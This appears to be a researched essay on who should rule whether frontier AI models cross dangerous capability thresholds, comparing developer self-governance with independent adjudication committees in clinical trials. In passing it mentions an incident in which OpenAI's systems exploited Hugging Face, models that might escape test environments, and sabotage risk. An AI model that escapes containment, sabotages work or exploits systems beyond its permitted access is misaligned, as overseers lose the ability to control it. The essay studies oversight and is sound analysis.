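# Who should rule on whether an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold

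## How AI developers rule on their own capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards around a model. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies adopt policies based on these thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

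The company that builds a powerful new model is nearly always the one that rules on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A ruling that it has can oblige the company to spend money, delay a launch or stop training, so the company has a stake in the outcome.

The thresholds describe what a model could do in the world. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one where a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking, High and, above it, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack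 on a hardened target given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research where a model could do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Nobody can test for dangerous capabilities directly, because that would mean letting someone try to cause real harm with the model. Testers instead use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting or attacks on practice networks, and then someone has to judge what the results mean.

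### Five acts between a definition and a release

When people speak of a company "evaluating" a model, they are often combining at least five separate steps: defining the threshold, measuring the model, ruling on whether it has crossed the threshold, choosing the safeguards, and deciding whether to release it. Measuring the model includes elicitation, the effort to draw out its full ability during testing.

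OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows that defining a threshold, testing a model, taking precautions and ruling on whether the model has crossed the threshold can be separate steps. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical hacking ability in April 2025. In early August 2026, its staff spent a few days testing the unreleased model and also drew on expert assessments. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It tightened security, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a definite ruling that the model met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Whether and how to release it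 was a separate decision.

Measuring a model's capabilities is separate from ruling on whether it has crossed a threshold, though people easily confuse the two. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but reaching one shows only that a model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI makes the ruling through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European law, adds that some tests can help rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has reached it.

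Anthropic went further and gave up preset tests altogether in October 2024. It argued that they could miss emerging risks or prove too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Both companies have reasonable grounds for this, but their approach means that two honest people could read the same results and rule differently, and that someone with a stake in the ruling could favor one outcome without falsifying any results.

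### Who drafts, who reviews and who signs

Anthropic now rules on its thresholds as part of a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. The report covers its public models and some internal ones, and discusses whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comment too.

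The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development or deployment should proceed in light of it. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

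Anthropic commits to an outside review when a report covers a model that the company has itself concluded is past its automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge that conclusion. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may hold no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a report with almost nothing removed, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Apart from a duty of confidentiality, they may publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

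The rule for when a review is required is weaker than the terms of the review itself. Review is compulsory only after a ruling that a model has crossed the threshold, so if Anthropic wrongly rules that a model has not crossed the one for automated research, it does not have to hold the review that might have caught the mistake. Rulings on biological weapons never trigger a compulsory review. A reviewer who disagrees with a ruling can say so publicly but cannot change it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

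OpenAI's procedure has more steps. Staff run the automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group may rule on whether the model has crossed a threshold. It may also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help from the model. In doubtful cases, the group also decides whether the framework covers a model. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

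The advisory group's conclusion is still only a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside input is optional throughout. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible", after it has decided that a model needs deeper testing, and the advisory group may seek an expert opinion.

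These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI still applied them to Astra in September 2026, but they may soon change. In August the company announced that it would revise the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes another framework, which OpenAI was drafting by the end of September and which would require staff to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it.

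Google DeepMind has published the least about who decides. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an "alert threshold" a little before each one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the Critical Capability Level, with internal and external experts "as needed". If the model has reached that level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough to make it acceptable. "The appropriate governance function" must accept that argument before the model is released publicly. Google DeepMind does not identify this function or its members.

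The function's task is to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind does not say who decides whether the model has reached the level in the first place, even though it deems a model judged not to have reached it acceptable for release as far as these risks go. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities and legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, called that section "thin", which seems fair.

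The three companies differ a good deal in how much they disclose and how many people are involved in the ruling, but none gives anyone outside the company a vote on it.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic had to rule on a model without knowing whether it had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that could give real help to amateurs trying to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

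The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force set a burden of proof, a rule for which conclusion holds when the evidence is uncertain. To keep a new model at ASL-2, Anthropic's staff had to write a report making a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under the procedure that applied from October 2024, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the same two people who sign today. If they could not accept the case, Anthropic could release the model only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

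Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it had not established that the model was past it either. It released the model on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations for weapons-related content), controlled exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who found ways around the defences, and tighter security for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy.

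Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 depended heavily on the burden of proof. If the rule had been that ASL-3 applies once Anthropic shows that a model is dangerous, the same evidence would have left the model at ASL-2. Preparation also made it much easier for Anthropic to rule against itself. It had published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months earlier, so a precautionary ruling did not mean shelving the model.

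On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard's explicit exclusion of insiders had previously covered only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards would allow this far more readily than a theft by one of a few employees. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic was narrowing a standard that it had written itself and would soon have to meet.

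Anthropic has since rewritten the policy completely, in version 3.0 of February 2026, and revised it four more times by July, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026). It no longer ties future thresholds to fixed lists of controls, which it came to regard as too rigid. Instead, it asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It has also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations while competitors do not. For the amateur-weapons threshold, it still promises protections at least as strong as those of 2025. In general, though, less now follows automatically from a positive ruling than when Anthropic ruled on Claude Opus 4.

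### Should the developer be the judge?

The first argument against letting developers rule on their own models is that a positive ruling can be expensive and delay their research. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the August announcement about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI was responding partly to the ruling and partly to an incident, not involving Astra, in which its systems had exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI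 models. Still, the expense and delay are large enough to influence anyone who has to approve such a ruling.

The people who make the final decision work for the company. At OpenAI it belongs to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, and at Anthropic to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together. A chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, which can influence a ruling even when everyone involved is honest. In February 2026 Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It candidly acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and a judge's interests do the most damage when assessments are subjective. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

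Defenders of self-judgment can cite Anthropic's ruling on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ruling on Astra, which show that internal procedures can produce decisions against the company's own interest. These rulings do not show how often the procedures miss a model that has crossed a threshold, because outsiders cannot tell a wrong negative ruling from a right one. A positive ruling also benefits the company somewhat, since it advertises how strong the model is.

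A better defence is that the developer knows more. It has the model first, along with the training history and the staff best at getting results out of it. This advantage is especially large in automated research. Google DeepMind notes that it can look at how much AI is speeding up its own work, and that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. An outside judge would depend on the developer for much of this information.

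Speed also matters, because a model that may be able to break out of its test environment is an immediate problem. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests and announced it the next day, whereas Anthropic allows its outside reviewers a month. Secrecy matters too, because a full account of why a model is dangerous may itself contain dangerous information, training methods that competitors would want and, for nuclear weapons, classified material.

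These are good reasons for the developer to do the measuring and assemble the dossier of evidence for the ruling, but weaker reasons for it to make the ruling. On speed, OpenAI took precautions in the Astra case as soon as it had a provisional finding, then needed 25 days to reach a definite one. An outside body could have ruled in that time with the precautions already in force. On secrecy, Anthropic's own rules let a reviewer read an almost complete report under a duty of confidentiality, so the company evidently thinks it can manage the risk of leaks.

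The harder obstacle is that hardly anyone else is in a position to make these rulings. Anthropic observes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own, and calls its arrangement an experiment. Yet it concludes in the same policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic, which rules on its own models, would thus prefer outside rulings if its competitors were also bound by them.

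Medicine has a precedent for separating the ruling from a developer's other work. The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the company that makes the drug, gains if few patients on it have heart attacks, and deciding whether a patient had one often takes judgment. Many large trials therefore leave that decision to a clinical events committee, a panel of physicians who are independent of the sponsor and apply definitions fixed in advance. The sponsor still pays for the trial, helps design it and collects much of the evidence. This separation, which AI developers have not made, has existed in trials long enough to leave a published record of disputes, including some over cases that never reached the committee and some over the definitions it had to apply. The comparison is imperfect because a trial committee may classify hundreds of events, so a single mistake seldom decides the outcome, while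 an AI developer usually makes one ruling per threshold for each model.

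## The PURSUIT trial: how a committee independent of the sponsor classifies outcomes

PURSUIT was a trial of eptifibatide, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping into clots. It enrolled 10,948 patients at 726 hospitals in 27 countries. All had an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart that can lead to a heart attack. Patients were randomly assigned to receive eptifibatide or a placebo, and the main endpoint was whether a patient died or had a new heart attack within 30 days. Two drug companies, COR Therapeutics and Schering-Plough, funded the study.

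Heart attacks are harder to count than deaths because a patient's symptoms, blood tests and heart tracing can contradict one another, so PURSUIT had a clinical events committee decide whether a heart attack had occurred. The trial also kept the hospitals' own answers, so the two sets of decisions can be compared. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) describes how the committee worked.

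### How one suspected heart attack became a ruling

A hypothetical patient enters the trial with chest pain but no heart attack. On the fourth day, a blood test shows a slightly high level of CK-MB, an enzyme that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The patient feels fine, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, hasn't changed. The hospital's doctor records "no heart attack" on the trial's form.

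In many trials the committee would not review the Prague patient, because it sees only the events that hospitals report. PURSUIT's committee also looked for cases itself. Hospitals had to send in every enzyme result for every patient, along with ECGs from fixed points in the trial, and monitors checked the enzyme values against the original records. A separate laboratory, which did not know who was on the drug, read the ECGs. A computer program then searched all of this for signs of a heart attack after enrolment: high enzymes, a suspicious ECG, a new episode of poor blood supply to the heart, an urgent procedure to reopen an artery, or a hospital's report of a heart attack. The search was deliberately broad. It referred 5,005 patients to the committee, 46% of everyone in the trial, and the Prague patient would have been among them.

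Staff at the Duke Clinical Research Institute in North Carolina then assembled a dossier of the trial's forms, the discharge summary, the enzyme results, the ECGs and a worksheet summarising the case. They had physicians translate foreign records into English where possible.

Two physicians read the dossier independently, without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Their answer stood if they agreed. Otherwise, the dossier went to a panel of cardiologists, who had to reach a consensus without knowing the treatment or the first two physicians' conclusions. Reviewers could ask for more records, and the review started again when these arrived, so that every decision on a case rested on similar documents. To check the first stage, the panel also reviewed a tenth of the cases on which the first two physicians had agreed, and found no inconsistencies.

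The Prague patient would probably have met the trial's definition, which accepted a single CK-MB reading above the normal limit, provided that CK-MB made up at least 3% of the broader enzyme total. The definition did not require pain or a change in the ECG.

Trials normally store rulings like this in a database that the data managers lock once the committee has closed its last case. The statisticians find out which patients were on the drug only after the lock. If they found out earlier, someone unhappy with the result could change it by reopening a few borderline cases.

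For the same reason, the reviewers did not know which treatment each patient had received. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor their doctors know this, and a placebo that looks like the drug keeps them from finding out. In an open-label trial everyone knows, often because the treatment can't be hidden. Patients can tell, for example, whether they have had an operation. An open-label trial can still blind its adjudicators if someone first edits each dossier to remove the treatment's name, the dosing notes and anything else that would reveal it.

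Striking out words does not always hide which treatment a patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, excluded trials where the evidence itself revealed the treatment, as when X-rays showed ceramic material from the new procedure.

### What a charter fixes, and who may serve

A committee's charter settles all of this before the first case arrives. A charter template published by the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2016) opens with a page where the chair and every member sign and date their approval. It then describes the trial, explains why it needs adjudication, and bars investigators who are treating patients in the trial from serving on the committee.

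A charter then defines each endpoint in detail. PURSUIT's definitions, for example, specified what multiple of the normal enzyme level counted after bypass surgery. The charter also sets out how cases reach the committee, what goes into the dossier, what must be withheld from the reviewers, how many of them read each case, and what happens when they disagree.

Trials handle these parts differently. CUPID (in full, *Assessment of Cutting-Balloon Angioplasty with Novel Bioabsorbable Polymer-Coated Everolimus-Eluting Stent*) is a trial of treatments for hardened coronary arteries. Its protocol requires the committee to write down at the start the minimum data it needs and the steps it will follow to classify an event. In seven heart trials that the drug company Novartis ran, two experts reviewed each case, the committee discussed any disagreement, and the chair broke ties.

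*CHARITY*, the protocol for a trial of a heart-failure drug in patients with Chagas disease, adds a training meeting where adjudicators go over the definitions and practise on test cases. The adjudicators then state in writing whether they agree with the hospital's interpretation, and a single member can decide a case. This seems weaker than PURSUIT's procedure. PURSUIT's reviewers could also see the hospital's interpretation, because the dossiers included its form, but two of them had to produce their own answers.

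The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, encourages these committees but does not generally require them. Its 2006 guidance on trial oversight said that sponsors "may also choose" to set one up to check whether reported endpoints meet the protocol's criteria. In February 2024 the agency issued a new draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*. A data monitoring committee is a different body, which looks at the results as they accumulate and can advise the sponsor to stop the trial. According to a summary of the draft in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2024), the FDA expects data monitoring committees not to adjudicate endpoints, because they may have seen how the two treatment groups compare.

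Clinical events committees long had no standard definition of independence. Clinical research organizations from the United States, Europe and Australia agreed on one in the consensus statement *Independence of clinical events committees* (Spitzer, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2022). Adjudicators are independent if, apart from their work on the committee, they are not primarily involved in designing, funding, sponsoring, organizing, conducting, analyzing or regulating the trial. They must also have no conflicts of interest with the sponsor, the manufacturer, the steering committee, the coordinating centre, the participating hospitals, the statistician, the regulators or several other parties. A financial benefit, an advisory role (even an unpaid one), a position with decision-making power or a close family tie counts as a conflict if it could influence the adjudicator's objectivity, or if others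 could think that it does.

PURSUIT's committee would probably fail this demanding standard. It was independent of the hospitals and the drug companies, but it was a group within the trial's own North American coordinating centre, and it helped to define the endpoints and write the computer search that found its cases. Mahaffey, who led both published studies of PURSUIT's committee, also co-wrote the 2022 definition, so the field's idea of independence appears to have tightened over those two decades. Under that definition, an adjudicator is supposed to have no stake of any kind in the trial, which excludes regulators as well as companies.

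### Why the committee counted 1,415 heart attacks and the hospitals 766

The committee and the hospitals disagreed about 983 patients, 20% of those the committee reviewed. In 816 cases the committee found a heart attack that the hospital had not reported, and in 167 it rejected one that the hospital had reported. In total, the committee counted 1,415 heart attacks, nearly twice the 766 that the hospitals reported.

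The committee and the site investigators were working from the same written definition. The organisers had put it in the protocol, presented it at meetings and repeated it in newsletters. To find out why the two groups had disagreed, cardiologists reread the disputed cases after the trial's main results were out, still without knowing which patients had received the drug. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues (2001) reported the findings in *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments*.

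A third of the 816 heart attacks that only the committee found were like the Prague patient's, a rise in enzymes with no symptoms and no change in the ECG. Another quarter were enzyme rises after bypass surgery, and 11% followed procedures to open an artery. Doctors call small rises like these "enzyme leaks" and often do not regard them as heart attacks. They may also be reluctant to diagnose a heart attack in a patient they are treating. But 27% of the 816 cases had clinical evidence of a poor blood supply as well as enzyme or ECG evidence of a heart attack. These cases are much harder to explain as a difference of opinion about trivial leaks.

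The hospitals also counted 167 heart attacks that the committee did not. The most common mistake, in 64 cases, was to count the heart attack that had brought the patient into hospital, which the protocol excluded. In another 34 cases, the patient had a new episode of poor blood supply but no evidence of actual damage. In 29, the doctor suspected a heart attack at the time of death but had no evidence to support it.

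The choice of count considerably changed how good the drug looked. The table compares the 4,722 patients on the higher dose of eptifibatide with the 4,739 on placebo.

| Outcome at 30 days, and who counted | Eptifibatide | Placebo | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or heart attack, committee | 14.2% | 15.7% | 1.5 points | 9.6% | 0.042 |
| Death or heart attack, hospitals | 8.1% | 10.0% | 1.9 points | 19.0% | 0.0007 |
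| Heart attack alone, committee | 12.6% | 13.6% | 1.0 points | 7.4% | 0.137 |
| Heart attack alone, hospitals | 6.2% | 7.8% | 1.6 points | 20.5% | 0.002 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Eptifibatide's benefit was clearly significant by the hospitals' count but only just significant by the committee's official count. For heart attacks alone, the benefit was not significant by the committee's count.

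The hospital doctors probably did not favor the drug. The placebo was there to stop them from knowing who was on eptifibatide, and they under-reported heart attacks in both groups. Subtracting the hospitals' count from the committee's shows that the committee added a net 5.8 percentage points to the heart attack rate on placebo and 6.4 points to the rate on the drug. Adding roughly the same number of events to both groups shrinks the relative benefit even when nobody is biased.

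The evidence is mixed on whether the extra heart attacks the committee found mattered medically. The best evidence that they did comes from later deaths. Between 30 days and six months, 5.4% of patients whose heart attack only the committee had found died, compared with 5.7% of those whose heart attack the hospital had also recognised. The rate was 2.3% when only the hospital had reported a heart attack and 2.1% when neither had. The committee seems to have been identifying patients who were in more danger.

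However, leaving aside heart attacks that followed surgery or other procedures, the cardiologists who reread the cases rated 98 of the 540 that only the committee had found (18%) as ones that only some clinicians would accept. The share was 2% in North America and 42% in Latin America. Reclassifying those 98 patients as having had no heart attack made the drug look somewhat better, moving the main result to 13.3% against 14.9% (P = 0.021). Mahaffey and colleagues conceded that the definition may have been too inclusive and recommended that trials not count such doubtful events.

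That concession is about the definition more than the committee. The committee applied its rule consistently and without knowing whom it favoured, but it could not correct for a threshold that was too low. The sponsor's result depended on that threshold about as much as on anyone's honesty.

### Do committees usually change the result?

PURSUIT is only one trial, and adjudication is expensive, so several groups have pooled results from many trials to find out whether adjudication is worth the expense. They mostly use a measure called the ratio of odds ratios.

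The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds on the treatment by the odds on the comparison, so a figure below 1 means the event had lower odds on the treatment. For death or heart attack in PURSUIT, the odds ratio is about 0.79 from the hospital doctors' figures and about 0.89 from the committee's. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.89, which matches the committee's odds ratio only by coincidence. A result of exactly 1 would mean the committee made no difference to the estimate, and a result below 1 means the hospital doctors' figures made the treatment look more effective than the committee's did.

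Pogue, Walter and Yusuf (2009), in *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes*, pooled all ten cardiovascular outcome trials that one Canadian institute had run between 1993 and 2006, with 95,038 participants and more than 9,000 events in total. The pooled ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.97 to 1.02. Adjudication also barely changed the number of events. Pogue and colleagues concluded that supporters of adjudication still had to show it was worth the effort, but noted that few of the trials were open-label and that all ten came from the same centre.

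A larger Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues, covered 47 trials from across medicine with 275,078 patients. It included only outcomes that require some judgment and that both a committee and local assessors had classified. The average ratio was again 1.00, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

More recent studies of particular diseases have mostly found the same. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reported a pooled ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) across 14 trials that counted strokes, alone or together with other events. They also found that the committees in nine trials cost between about £2,700 and £135,600 each, and that the average cost per outcome corrected by a committee was £2,295.

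*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) studied the seven Novartis trials, which were all double-blind and had 46,691 patients in total. The committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure that local doctors had reported, depending on the trial. Rejecting the rest did not alter the estimates of how well the treatments worked. The other main finding was that patients whose admission the committee had rejected went on to die at about the same rate as patients whose admission it had confirmed (36.4% and 36.7% in the largest heart-failure trial of the seven). Some of the researchers work for Novartis, which would save money if it could drop adjudication, but this finding is hard to dismiss.

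This is the opposite of PURSUIT, where the committee's count predicted later deaths better than the hospitals' count did. One possible reason is that a committee with strict criteria sometimes rejects an event because the paperwork is incomplete, even though the local doctor was right. A ruling of "no" can therefore mean just that the paperwork didn't prove the event occurred.

### Why unblinded assessors are a different matter

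Taken alone, these studies suggest that adjudication adds expense but changes little. Hróbjartsson and colleagues instead examined what happens when the person judging the outcome knows who received the new treatment. They found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which one assessor knew and another, judging the same outcome, did not.

On average, assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% (pooled ratio 0.64, interval 0.43 to 0.96). The estimate is not precise. Individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and an analysis of the 12 trials with the most detailed data found a smaller effect, with a ratio of 0.76. But the pattern looks a lot like wishful thinking, since unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer treatment failures than blinded ones among control patients and 35% fewer among patients who had the new treatment.

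In the typical trial, the two assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying only about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So an outside reviewer who agrees with most of an AI developer's rulings has not shown that the developer is unbiased, because the developer's rulings in the few disputed cases could all err in the same direction.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later gathered 47 studies of blinding. The most reliable comparisons, between blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they rated as moderate-certainty evidence. Comparisons between separate trials gave a similar ratio (0.82) but with low certainty, and the one such study that adjusted for other differences between trials found no exaggeration. So the bias is probably real, but probably smaller than the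 2012 figure suggests.

How can committees make no difference on average when unblinded assessors are biased? Mostly because the local doctors in the first group of studies did not know the treatment either. In 35 of the 47 trials in Cochrane's review, the local assessors were blind. A doctor who does not know who is on the drug can be careless, or too strict, or bad at reading ECGs, but those errors fall on both groups of patients more or less equally. A committee that corrects them makes the data cleaner and leaves the comparison roughly where it was. (PURSUIT shows that "roughly" can still matter when a result is close to the line.)

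Errors that favour one treatment are far more damaging than errors that don't. Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations of a blinded trial with 5,000 patients, a 20% event rate and a moderately effective treatment. Assessors would have to misclassify about 65% of the events to change the result, but if the errors all favoured one treatment, misclassifying between 2% and 6% of the patients was enough. They add that no real stroke trial is known to have reached a wrong conclusion this way.

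A developer ruling on its own AI model is like an unblinded assessor, because it knows which answer would suit it. Most of the large studies that found no benefit from adjudication come from trials with blinded assessors, so they are poor evidence that developers can do without it.

The kind of outcome also matters. The trials in the 2012 study mostly measured outcomes such as whether a wound had healed or how bad a patient's chest pain was. The ratio was 0.55 for outcomes that left the most room for judgment and 0.93 for those that left a moderate amount, although a formal test for a trend was inconclusive. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that had lumped objective and subjective outcomes together, and found almost no effect of blinding, with a ratio of 1.01. Strokes and heart attacks, the most common outcomes in the studies of committees,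 are closer to the objective end. In one large stroke trial, local doctors and adjudicators recorded almost the same number of patients with serious adverse events, but they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused an event. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold is surely more like judging the cause of an event than recording that it happened.

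Cancer trials don't fit this explanation well. Many are open-label, and deciding whether a tumour has grown on a scan takes judgment, yet Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* that local doctors hardly exaggerate the benefits. For the time until the disease got worse, the equivalent ratio across 92 trial reports was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98), a slight tilt in favour of the new drug. For tumour shrinkage, it was 1.00 across 74 reports. Both the FDA and its European counterpart recommend central reading of scans in such trials, but Funada and colleagues point out that little evidence supported this advice.

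However, among reports that said both local doctors and central reviewers had assessed disease progression, only 62% gave both results. For tumour shrinkage, the figure was 54%. Industry had funded 93% of the reports in the analysis. If sponsors tended to leave out the second reading when the two disagreed, the published reports would show more agreement than the trials found. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails asking researchers for the missing data and received 15 replies, only one of which contained enough information to use. They still recommend central reviewers for open-label cancer trials until someone can settle the question.

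The last part of the explanation is how cases reach the committee. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out every trial in which a blinded committee had only rechecked unblinded clinicians' work, because such committees often know what the clinician decided or see only the events that the clinician reported. Cochrane's review included such trials, and separating them from the rest gives a suggestive result. In ten trials where the committee ruled only on events that unblinded local staff had identified, the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27), with no sign that local staff had exaggerated the treatment's benefit. In two trials where the committee found its cases independently of unblinded staff, as PURSUIT's did with its computer search, the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12), which would mean that local staff had greatly exaggerated the benefit.

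Two trials are very few, and neither of these figures is distinguishable from 1 on its own. But the difference between the groups of trials was statistically significant, and one simple explanation is that a committee that receives only what local staff send can remove events but cannot add ones they never reported. If an unblinded doctor dismisses a patient's chest pain on the new drug and leaves it off the form, the event will be missing from both the committee's count and the hospital's, so the two counts will agree.

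## The RECORD and PLATO trials: disputes over what reached the committee

RECORD was an open-label trial of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. The doctors who decided what to report to its clinical events committee knew which patients were taking the drug, though the committee did not. European regulators rejected rosiglitazone in October 1999, then approved it nine months later on condition that the company run two more trials. RECORD was the one meant to show whether the drug harmed the heart. It ran from 2001 to 2008 and compared 2,220 patients taking rosiglitazone plus one of two older treatments, metformin or a sulfonylurea, with 2,227 taking both older treatments.

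Hospitals had to report every death and hospital admission. Quintiles, a company that runs parts of trials for sponsors, checked the reports, hid which treatment each patient had received, and sent the files to the committee, where two physicians read each one. Monitors visited the hospitals, and Quintiles' process included screening serious side effects for missed cases, but the committee ruled only on deaths and admissions. The trial had no equivalent of PURSUIT's search of every patient's enzyme results.

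The main endpoint was death from cardiovascular causes or admission to hospital for them. It occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group, which looked reassuring. But in 2007 the cardiologist Steve Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski had pooled the results of many shorter GSK trials and found more heart attacks on the drug. RECORD could not rule that out. Its committee counted 64 patients with heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 56 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63. (A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups. Above 1, they occurred faster on rosiglitazone.)

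### What an FDA reviewer found in RECORD's case files

In October 2009 the FDA asked Thomas Marciniak, one of its medical officers, to review the cardiovascular events in the RECORD trial. Cohen (2010) described the review in *Rosiglitazone*, an investigation for the medical journal The BMJ. FDA rules require companies to submit individual patients' case report forms as well as the statistics, and one RECORD patient's file ran to 1,438 pages. Marciniak read 549 files, 278 from the rosiglitazone group and 271 from the comparison group. He picked 100 of them at random, and the rest came from patients whose adjudication had been disputed.

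Marciniak found 70 serious problems, such as missed endpoints and missing information, and they favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. Eight patients should have been referred to the committee but were not, and all eight were taking rosiglitazone. If treatment had no bearing on referral, all eight would be in the same group less than 1% of the time. But Marciniak listed 11 kinds of problem, so one of them might look lopsided by chance.

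RECORD had 4,447 patients but so few heart attacks that even eight cases mattered. Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone would raise the relative risk to 1.4 and make it statistically significant.

His review also had weaknesses. Most of the files came from disputed cases, so the 13% problem rate is a poor guide to the other 3,900 patients. Another FDA reviewer later complained that Marciniak seemed to have blacked out the treatment names himself before reading the files, which would not have properly blinded him. At a public meeting of FDA advisers in July 2010, the FDA official Ellis Unger took the concerns seriously but called the evidence of biased adjudication "exploratory", according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. GSK denied wrongdoing and pointed out that an FDA inspection had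 found no pervasive problems with the data.

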